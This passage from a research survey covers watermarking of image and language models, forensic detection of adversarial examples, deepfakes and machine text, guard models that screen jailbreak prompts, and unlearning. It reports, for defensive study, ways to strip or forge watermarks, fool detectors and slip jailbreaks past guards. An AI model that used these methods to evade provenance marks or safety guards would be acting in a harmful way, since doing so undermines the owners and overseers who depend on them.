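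The group's method needs three pieces of training:

1. **Embedding.** A network hides a picture, such as a logo, in each output. Its training penalises differences in pixels and in visual features, and a second network tries to tell marked images from clean ones.
2. **Extraction.** Another network learns to recover the logo from marked images and a blank picture from clean ones. It must also recover the same logo from every marked image. Without that requirement, it found only a faint mark or none in a surrogate's outputs.
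3. **Adversarial training.** The owner plays the thief, trains one surrogate model, and continues to train the extractor on that model's imperfect outputs.

The owner trains against only one surrogate, a U-Net (a common image-to-image network) trained with squared pixel error loss. For other surrogates, the table gives the share of test images from which the extractor recovered a nearly exact logo.

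| Surrogate architecture and loss | Removing ribs from X-rays | Removing rain from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network, squared error | 93% | 100% |
| Residual network, 9 blocks, squared error | 100% | 100% |
| Residual network, 16 blocks, squared error | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, squared error | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, absolute error | 100% | 100% |
| U-Net, squared error and adversarial loss | 100% | 99% |
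| U-Net, perceptual and adversarial loss | 71% | 100% |

A small classifier that only decides whether a logo is present did even better, scoring 94% in the hardest case and 100% in the others. Without the third stage, the success rate in the 2020 tests was 0% for all four architectures.

A weak copy can escape detection. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the plain network from 256 channels to 8, recovery of the logo fell from 99% to 3%, but the copy also became bad at removing ribs. The method has a more serious gap, which they acknowledge. It is not robust enough when the thief randomly crops and resizes the images before training, since this destroys the regularity that the copy would otherwise learn.

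### Marks inside the weights

A thief who has the model file can delete a separate marking step. Gaussian Shading has the same problem, because whoever runs the model can start from ordinary random numbers instead. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey, distinguishes between marks in a model's outputs, marks in its internal components, and marks that appear in response to special trigger inputs. The group's two schemes for openly shared models fit more than one of these categories, because the owner writes the mark into the weights but reads it from the model's output.

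Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, protect customised versions of Stable Diffusion, which their makers share or sell online. A user can replace the model's decoder and hardly notice the difference. Feng and colleagues therefore mark the U-Net, the part that removes noise step by step and contains the custom style. They first train a pattern that depends on the message but not on the picture, and then teach the U-Net to add it to everything it generates. The change to a weight matrix has the form

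ΔW = A · S · B,

where A and B are narrow matrices and the diagonal matrix S encodes the message. To give each buyer a different message, the owner changes S and does not have to retrain anything. During training, the target is the original model's own prediction plus the pattern, which keeps the style from drifting towards the training images.

The mark holds 48 bits. Bit accuracy was 95.8% on untouched images and averaged 91.9% over seven distortions, and swapping the decoder made almost no difference. At 100 bits, the figures fell to 90.1% and 83.5%. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs gradually destroyed both the mark and the custom style. Feng and colleagues argue that this protects the owner because thieves rarely have the private images behind a style. They tested only one model and one public dataset, so it is unclear whether someone with pictures in a similar style could remove the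 mark and keep the style.

Two buyers can also average their copies of the model. The merged model keeps the bits on which the two marks agree and gives random values for the rest. For two random 48-bit marks, the result would match each buyer's mark in about 36 bits, short of the 41 needed for detection. An owner who expects buyers to collude would need a code designed to resist collusion.

*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) marks language models using questions that have many correct answers, such as naming five random whole numbers that satisfy (x − 0)(x − 101) < 0. The choice of numbers and their order encode the message. In a miniature version, the model names two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The possible answers, numbered from 0, are (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,3), (3,1) and (3,2), so the answer "2, 1" stands for the number 2, or binary 10. The real scheme picks five numbers out of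 89, which allows 89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85 answers, or about 5 billion, enough for 32 bits per question.

Li and colleagues make the model give the chosen answers through model editing, which changes single facts without retraining. It treats one layer as a table that links an internal description of a question, the key, to an answer. The edit Δ changes the answers to the secret questions and ideally leaves all others unchanged, so that ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ contains the keys for everything else stored in the model. They repeat the edit until the model gives the chosen answers, and add random noise to the keys while calculating it. The noise imitates the effect of later tampering, much as a distortion layer does for images.

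Embedding 32 bits took under 20 seconds, compared with almost two hours for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues read marks of up to 128 bits without error from five models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and repeated the result on one with 14 billion. After three rounds of fine-tuning on 2,000 texts, more than 90% of the answers were still correct in every model but Qwen-7B. The mark survived fine-tuning far better than the reversible network watermark did, although a company that adapts a stolen model would probably train it on much more text. Li and colleagues call the mark performance-lossless because benchmark scores barely changed, which is a weaker standard than the one used for Gaussian Shading.

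### Marking text by replacing words

A company that rents a language model through an online interface often sees only the finished text, so it cannot change the model's weights or word probabilities. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for such companies to mark the text after it is generated. A hash of each word and the word before it yields a 0 or a 1, and in ordinary text the two are about equally common. The scheme replaces some of the 0-words with synonyms that yield a 1, and the detector tests whether there are too many ones. In a passage of 200 eligible words, 130 ones would be about four standard deviations above the expected 100. Paraphrasing weakens the signal because each new word and the word after it get new random bits. According to the abstract, it was difficult to remove the mark by translating the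 text into another language and back, polishing it or swapping synonyms without damaging the meaning. But the design assumes that attackers will not rewrite the text completely, since that would defeat the purpose of using the service. This assumption is weak now that a second language model can rewrite the text for almost nothing. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) adds that the scheme can use only words with several good synonyms, needs a costly extra model to find them, and distorts the text.

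### Two marks in one model

Suppose Alice trains a model, marks it and sells access. Bob copies it, adds his own mark and accuses Alice of stealing from him. Each runs an extractor on the disputed model and finds their own mark.

If the false positive rates are low, both results are sound, but neither result settles the question. A mark is evidence that the holder of a particular key had contact with the model or its training data, but it carries no reliable date. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by writing a second logo over the first. Their standard extractor could no longer recover the original logo accurately, but after extra training against 90 other logos it succeeded at least 99% of the time, even with logos it had not seen. They concede that Bob's extractor would work too, and that only a protocol for settling claims can resolve the dispute.

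Alice may not even get a tie. In *High-frequency Matters*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), from outside the group, forged second marks in the outputs of image-processing networks and defeated existing schemes almost every time. They also proposed a defence. In EditMark, a rival who knew the form of the questions and the edited layer left between 3% and 40% of the original answers intact, depending on the model. When the rival did not know the form of the questions, between 4% and 74% survived.

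If Alice's mark survives, she can use an older copy of the model as evidence, because it lacks Bob's mark, while every version Bob has should contain hers. Bob's best response is to build an extractor that finds his logo in Alice's original. Such an extractor is easy to build by accident. When Zhang and colleagues left clean images out of the training, their own extractor found a logo in unmarked pictures. A court should therefore have each extractor tested on unrelated models and ask whether its owner fixed it in advance. Alice can prepare by depositing a hash of her key, extractor and mark with a trusted third party before anyone else gets access to the model. Bob cannot backdate such a deposit, and one he made before seeing her model would not match it.

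Dated checkpoints, training logs and proof of access to the training data would support Alice's account of who built the model. The legal claim also depends on what the licence allowed. *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (2019) describes the courts as a model owner's only recourse, and says that they are slow and expensive and require technical proof. With output marks, Alice must also rule out the possibility that the developer never queried her model. Her customers may have published marked images, and a developer who trained on pictures collected from the web could have picked up her mark that way.

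## Detecting fakes and making language models safer

A watermark only helps if someone embedded it, and people who want to deceive can use software that doesn't add one. An investigator then has to judge the file by its own statistics, which is called passive detection. The goal is the opposite of undetectability, since the investigator wants the test that best separates fake items from real ones. The more closely the fakes resemble real material, the less accurate even the best test can be.

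Passive detection also lacks the predictable false positive rate of a watermark. Investigators can't calculate how often a classifier will label a real photograph as fake, so they have to measure that rate on examples, and the result may not hold for other material.

### Adversarial examples as accidental steganography

Adversarial examples, which the group also used to protect privacy, resemble hidden messages because both disturb the usual relations between neighbouring pixels. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as "a sort of accidental steganography". In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used standard steganalysis tools to look for them. Researchers outside the group had proposed the same approach three months earlier in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018).

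The simpler of the two tools, called SPAM, turns an image into 686 numbers:

1. It takes the differences between neighbouring pixels in eight directions. This removes most of the picture's content and leaves mainly noise.
2. It keeps differences between −3 and 3, which gives seven possible values.
3. For every combination of three successive differences, it measures how often the third follows the first two. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 such probabilities.
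4. It averages the horizontal and vertical results, then the diagonal ones, and ends up with 2 × 343 = 686 numbers.

A set of simple linear classifiers then learns which values are typical of altered images. The larger tool, the Spatial Rich Model, predicts each pixel in 45 ways and derives 34,671 numbers from the errors.

Liu and colleagues also estimated where an attacker would change the image. For the gradient-based attacks, they computed attacks towards 100 randomly chosen classes and gave more weight to the pixels that mattered most. Steganalysts had already used this kind of weighting to detect hidden messages. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs, half of them adversarial, so guessing would score 50%. The earlier detector uses activity inside the attacked network instead of the pixels.

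| Attack | Earlier detector | Spatial Rich Model | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step, weakest setting | 83.0% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Iterative gradient attack, weakest setting | 78.6% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| DeepFool | 59.3% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 52.6% | 89.5% | 92.9% |

Liu and colleagues tested the detector each time on the same attack they had trained it on, which gave it an advantage. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. The best detector for the Carlini-Wagner attack flagged about 8% of normal images. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, it would raise about 80 false alarms for every attack it caught.

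Attackers had defeated many earlier detectors by fooling the detector and the classifier together. Liu and colleagues argue that this does not work directly against their detector, because it is not a neural network, and they call such an attack an open problem. This protection is weak because adversarial images often work on models they weren't designed for, and an attacker could train a neural network to imitate the detector and then attack the imitation. *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (2023), a review, lists a 2022 paper on detection when attackers also target the detector.

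### Fake faces

The same steganalysis features do badly on deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced or altered a face. *Multi-attentional Deepfake Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Spatial Rich Model reached 71% accuracy on high-quality videos and 56% on strongly compressed ones. Zhao and colleagues, including a co-author at Microsoft, used a neural network instead. They compare the task to telling two similar bird species apart by their beaks. A classifier that summarises the whole face can average away a small flaw near the mouth.

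Their network produces four attention maps, each highlighting a different region of the face. It takes the output of an early layer, which still contains fine texture, and subtracts a local average so that mostly noise-like detail remains. This resembles the first step of steganalysis. The network then collects the texture of each region separately and combines it with a summary of the whole face. Without further guidance, all four maps end up highlighting the same region, so the training penalises overlap. Training also blurs one region at random so that the network learns to use evidence from elsewhere.

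Zhao and colleagues trained the detector on FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 real videos with four forged versions of each. They measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a random fake a higher score than a random real item. The AUC was 99.8% on FaceForensics++ but only 67.4% on Celeb-DF, which was not used in training. Using four maps instead of one made almost no difference on Celeb-DF, where the one-map version scored 67.3%. A competing method scored higher on Celeb-DF (73.4%) but lower on FaceForensics++ (93.2%). In *Generalizing Face Forgery Detection with High-frequency Features* (2021), Luo, Zhang and colleagues, from outside the group, observed that few detectors at the time worked satisfactorily on forgeries made by a different algorithm from those in their training data.

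Compression also hurt, because it destroys fine texture. Accuracy fell from 97.6% on high-quality videos to 88.7% on strongly compressed ones.

Zhang has also worked on creating fakes. He is the last-listed author of *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), which describes a free program for swapping faces in videos. Most of his co-authors were freelancers. In its basic form, the program trains a shared encoder on both people's faces and a separate decoder for each person. To make a swap, it encodes one person's expression and decodes it as the other person's face.

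Petrov and colleagues say they built and released it partly because detectors need high-quality fakes to train on. Their methods produced some of the data for a million-dollar detection contest launched by Facebook and Microsoft. They also wanted to show the public what deepfakes can do, on the principle that "the best defense is a good offense", and to serve film-makers and entertainers. The benefit for detection is plausible, but their experiments measure only the quality of the fakes, not whether training on them improves detectors. The risk of misuse is clear, since the program runs on a machine with 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. But the code had been public since 2018, so the paper probably added little to that risk.

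### Text from models that keep changing

Text detectors have a similar problem with unfamiliar sources, and here the sources change every few months. Many detectors rely on a scoring model, a language model that measures how predictable a text is. Fast-DetectGPT, a widely used example, computes

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p(x) is the probability that the scoring model gives to the text x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log p for alternative wordings. A high d suggests that a machine wrote the text. The method works best when the scoring model resembles the model that wrote it.

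*EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 14 detectors on 29 model versions from seven families. For each version, the researchers collected 150 human and 150 machine texts in each of five categories: news, stories, biomedical answers, social media posts and academic writing. The table gives the average AUC for Fast-DetectGPT and for RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing.

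| Change of model | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, March to October 2024 | 91% → 65% | 84% → 82% |
| Claude Sonnet, February to October 2024 | 85% → 76% | 80% → 73% |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 80% → 73% | 79% → 75% |
| Qwen 7B, version 1.5 to 2.5 | 80% → 83% | 71% → 73% |

Detection usually, but not always, became harder. The largest drop came with the change from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5, which was more than a minor update. On academic writing, Fast-DetectGPT's score for Claude Haiku fell from 94% to 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

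Yu and colleagues compare detectors by dividing the average change in AUC by one plus its standard deviation. This shows whether a detector gets worse but does not measure how good it was initially. A detector based on the entropy of the text had the best average, yet its AUC on fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 was 39%.

They also tried two remedies. Adding text from the first GPT-4 version to one detector's training data raised its AUC on the next version from 81% to 86%. Replacing Fast-DetectGPT's scoring model with a pruned one, which had some of its weights removed, raised the detector's average on modified versions of LLaMA-2 from 81% to 90%. Part of that gain may have arisen because the new scoring model was also one of the models whose text the detector had to recognise.

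*WaveDetect* (2026) uses EvoBench to test a newer detector, but the benchmark's models date from 2024 or earlier. Watermarks, such as the group's synonym scheme, don't depend on a model's style, but they require the model provider's cooperation.

### Hallucination in image descriptions

The group's work on the reliability of language models draws little on information hiding. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to make models that describe images hallucinate less, that is, mention fewer things that are not in the picture. Huang, from USTC, did the work as an intern at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and some co-authors were from the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

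These models convert the image into tokens, put these before the text, and write the description one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the model spreads its attention over the earlier ones, with weights that add up to 1. Huang and colleagues noticed that many successive tokens often concentrate on the same earlier token, usually an uninformative one such as a full stop, which appears as a column on a chart of the weights. They suspect that the model uses such a token to summarise the text so far. The summary cannot hold all the detail of the image, so the model may rely on which things usually appear together. After mentioning a road, for instance, it may add cars that are not in the image.

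Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of such a column. Later parts of long descriptions, which come after more of these summary tokens, also contained more hallucinations. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because later parts are further from the image anyway. A better test is to suppress the pattern and see whether hallucinations become rarer.

OPERA does this during beam search, a method that keeps several partial sentences (here five), extends each of them and keeps the best. For each possible next token, it examines the attention among recently written tokens and computes

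φ = max over c of ∏ 50·ω(i, c),

where ω(i, c) is the weight that token i gives to token c, and the product runs over all tokens i from c to the latest. The factor of 50 makes weights above 0.02 count as more than 1. Five weights of 0.04 therefore give 2⁵ = 32, while five weights of 0.01 give only about 0.03. OPERA subtracts φ from the candidate's score, so the search favours sentences without strong columns.

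A column becomes visible only after several tokens, when every candidate may already contain the hallucination. OPERA therefore records the position of the strongest column at each recent step. If the same position comes up at least 15 times, OPERA returns to it and chooses a different next token. It can do this up to five times for one position, then goes back one token further.

The table shows the share of 500 detailed descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object. DoLa is an earlier decoding method for reducing hallucination, and greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token.

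| Model | Greedy | Beam search | DoLa | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8% | 55.6% | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8% | 30.6% | 32.2% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0% | 48.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| Shikra | 55.8% | 50.4% | 55.8% | 36.2% |

The improvement was large for Shikra, where the penalty alone reduced the rate to 41.8% and the rollback lowered it further. For LLaVA-1.5, the advantage over greedy decoding was two descriptions out of 500. OPERA also made descriptions slightly shorter, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. It helped little with yes-or-no questions, because the answers are too short for the column to form, and it cannot correct a model that misreads the image. All four models had about 7 billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest.

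Huang and colleagues call OPERA a "nearly free lunch" because it needs no extra data, training or outside model, but it does need more computation. The penalty depends on each candidate token's attention weights, so the model has to process a candidate before scoring it. With the default settings, the model processes 25 candidates per step, compared with five sequences in ordinary beam search, and each rollback discards text the model has already generated. OPERA also needs access to the attention weights, so customers who rent a model through an online interface cannot use it.

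### Guard models without written reasoning

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but it can fail. The group has studied such failures, including in an ACL 2026 paper on domain contexts. A guard model adds protection by checking each request before the main model answers. Guard models that write out their reasoning are better at spotting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), but the reasoning takes time.

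Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PSRT*, all at USTC, replace the written reasoning with a fixed block of numbers. They first fine-tune a model on 8,000 queries, half of them harmful, with reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Some of the harmless queries contain sensitive words, so the guard cannot rely on vocabulary alone. They then convert the reasoning texts into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They cut or pad these to a fixed length of 240 to 300 tokens, depending on the model, and average them position by position. Starting from this average, they adjust the block r to minimise

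−E[log π(a | q, r)],

where π is the probability that the guard gives to the correct answer a for a query q. In use, the guard reads the query followed by r and compares the probabilities of two markers, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". It does not have to write anything.

For openly harmful queries, the average detection rate stayed between 97% and 98% and changed by less than a point. The results for three kinds of jailbreak varied much more:

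| Guard based on | Written reasoning | PSRT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.3% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 60.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.5% | 65.3% |

With written reasoning, these guards had produced about 420 to 550 tokens per jailbreak. Across seven models and five datasets, the average F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.015. However, Llama Guard 3, an existing guard that also answers without reasoning, detected 72.1% of the same jailbreaks, a higher share than three of the four PSRT guards detected.

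The block is the same for every query, so it cannot contain analysis of any particular one, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as condensed reasoning. It is closer to a prompt tuned for classification during training, and tuning a prompt this way is an ordinary machine-learning technique.

### Making a model forget

Unlike a guard, which leaves the model's knowledge in place, unlearning tries to remove some of it, such as private or copyrighted material, without retraining the model from scratch. The traditional goal is a model that nobody can distinguish from one that never saw the material. This is close to the standard for undetectable steganography, although the methods come from machine learning.

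Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a collaboration with Sea AI Lab in Singapore, argue that unlearning should not aim to make a language model behave like one trained without the deleted data. Training that second model is usually too expensive, and its behaviour may be undesirable anyway. They examined such a model on a benchmark of invented authors, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its answers about authors it had never seen to be hallucinations. A person who has asked a company to delete their data might not want a model to invent facts about them instead. One author's parents, for example, were a civil engineer and an unemployed mother, but the model said they were a makeup artist and a research scientist.

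Common methods train the model to make the unwanted answers less likely but do not specify what it should do instead. Yuan and colleagues train it to maximise the entropy of its next-token prediction,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. The maximum occurs when every token is equally likely, so the model has no preferred answer to reveal. This gives up indistinguishability. Someone who asked about many people could notice which names produce random text and infer whose data the company had removed.

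The alternative is to train the model to reply that it does not know. Models trained this way tend to also refuse related questions that they should still answer. Yuan and colleagues add a training term meant to preserve those answers.

They also found that the usual measure, word overlap with the correct answer, misses obvious damage. One model correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then kept repeating the word "work", but its overlap score did not fall. They added measures of repetition, change in meaning and factual correctness. They then combined all six scores for retained knowledge with a harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one score is low. Five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give an ordinary average of 0.77 but a harmonic mean of 0.39. According to the abstract, both training changes worked for invented authors, for repeated rounds of unlearning and in a more realistic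 setting.

Researchers still disagree about whether to raise or lower the entropy. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) also raises it, but only among the most likely tokens, and says that doing so for the whole vocabulary takes a prohibitive amount of computation. That seems too strong, given that Yuan and colleagues had already done it. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a method that lowers the entropy instead, to make the model less likely to give an unwanted answer.

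The full title of *Leak@k* states that unlearning "does not make LLMs forget under probabilistic decoding". Probabilistic decoding means choosing each token at random according to its probability, so a test that asks each question once can miss a leak. If the forgotten answer has a 1% chance of appearing each time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing it. A model that actually gave every token the same probability would be much safer, because a specific answer of several words would almost never come up by chance.
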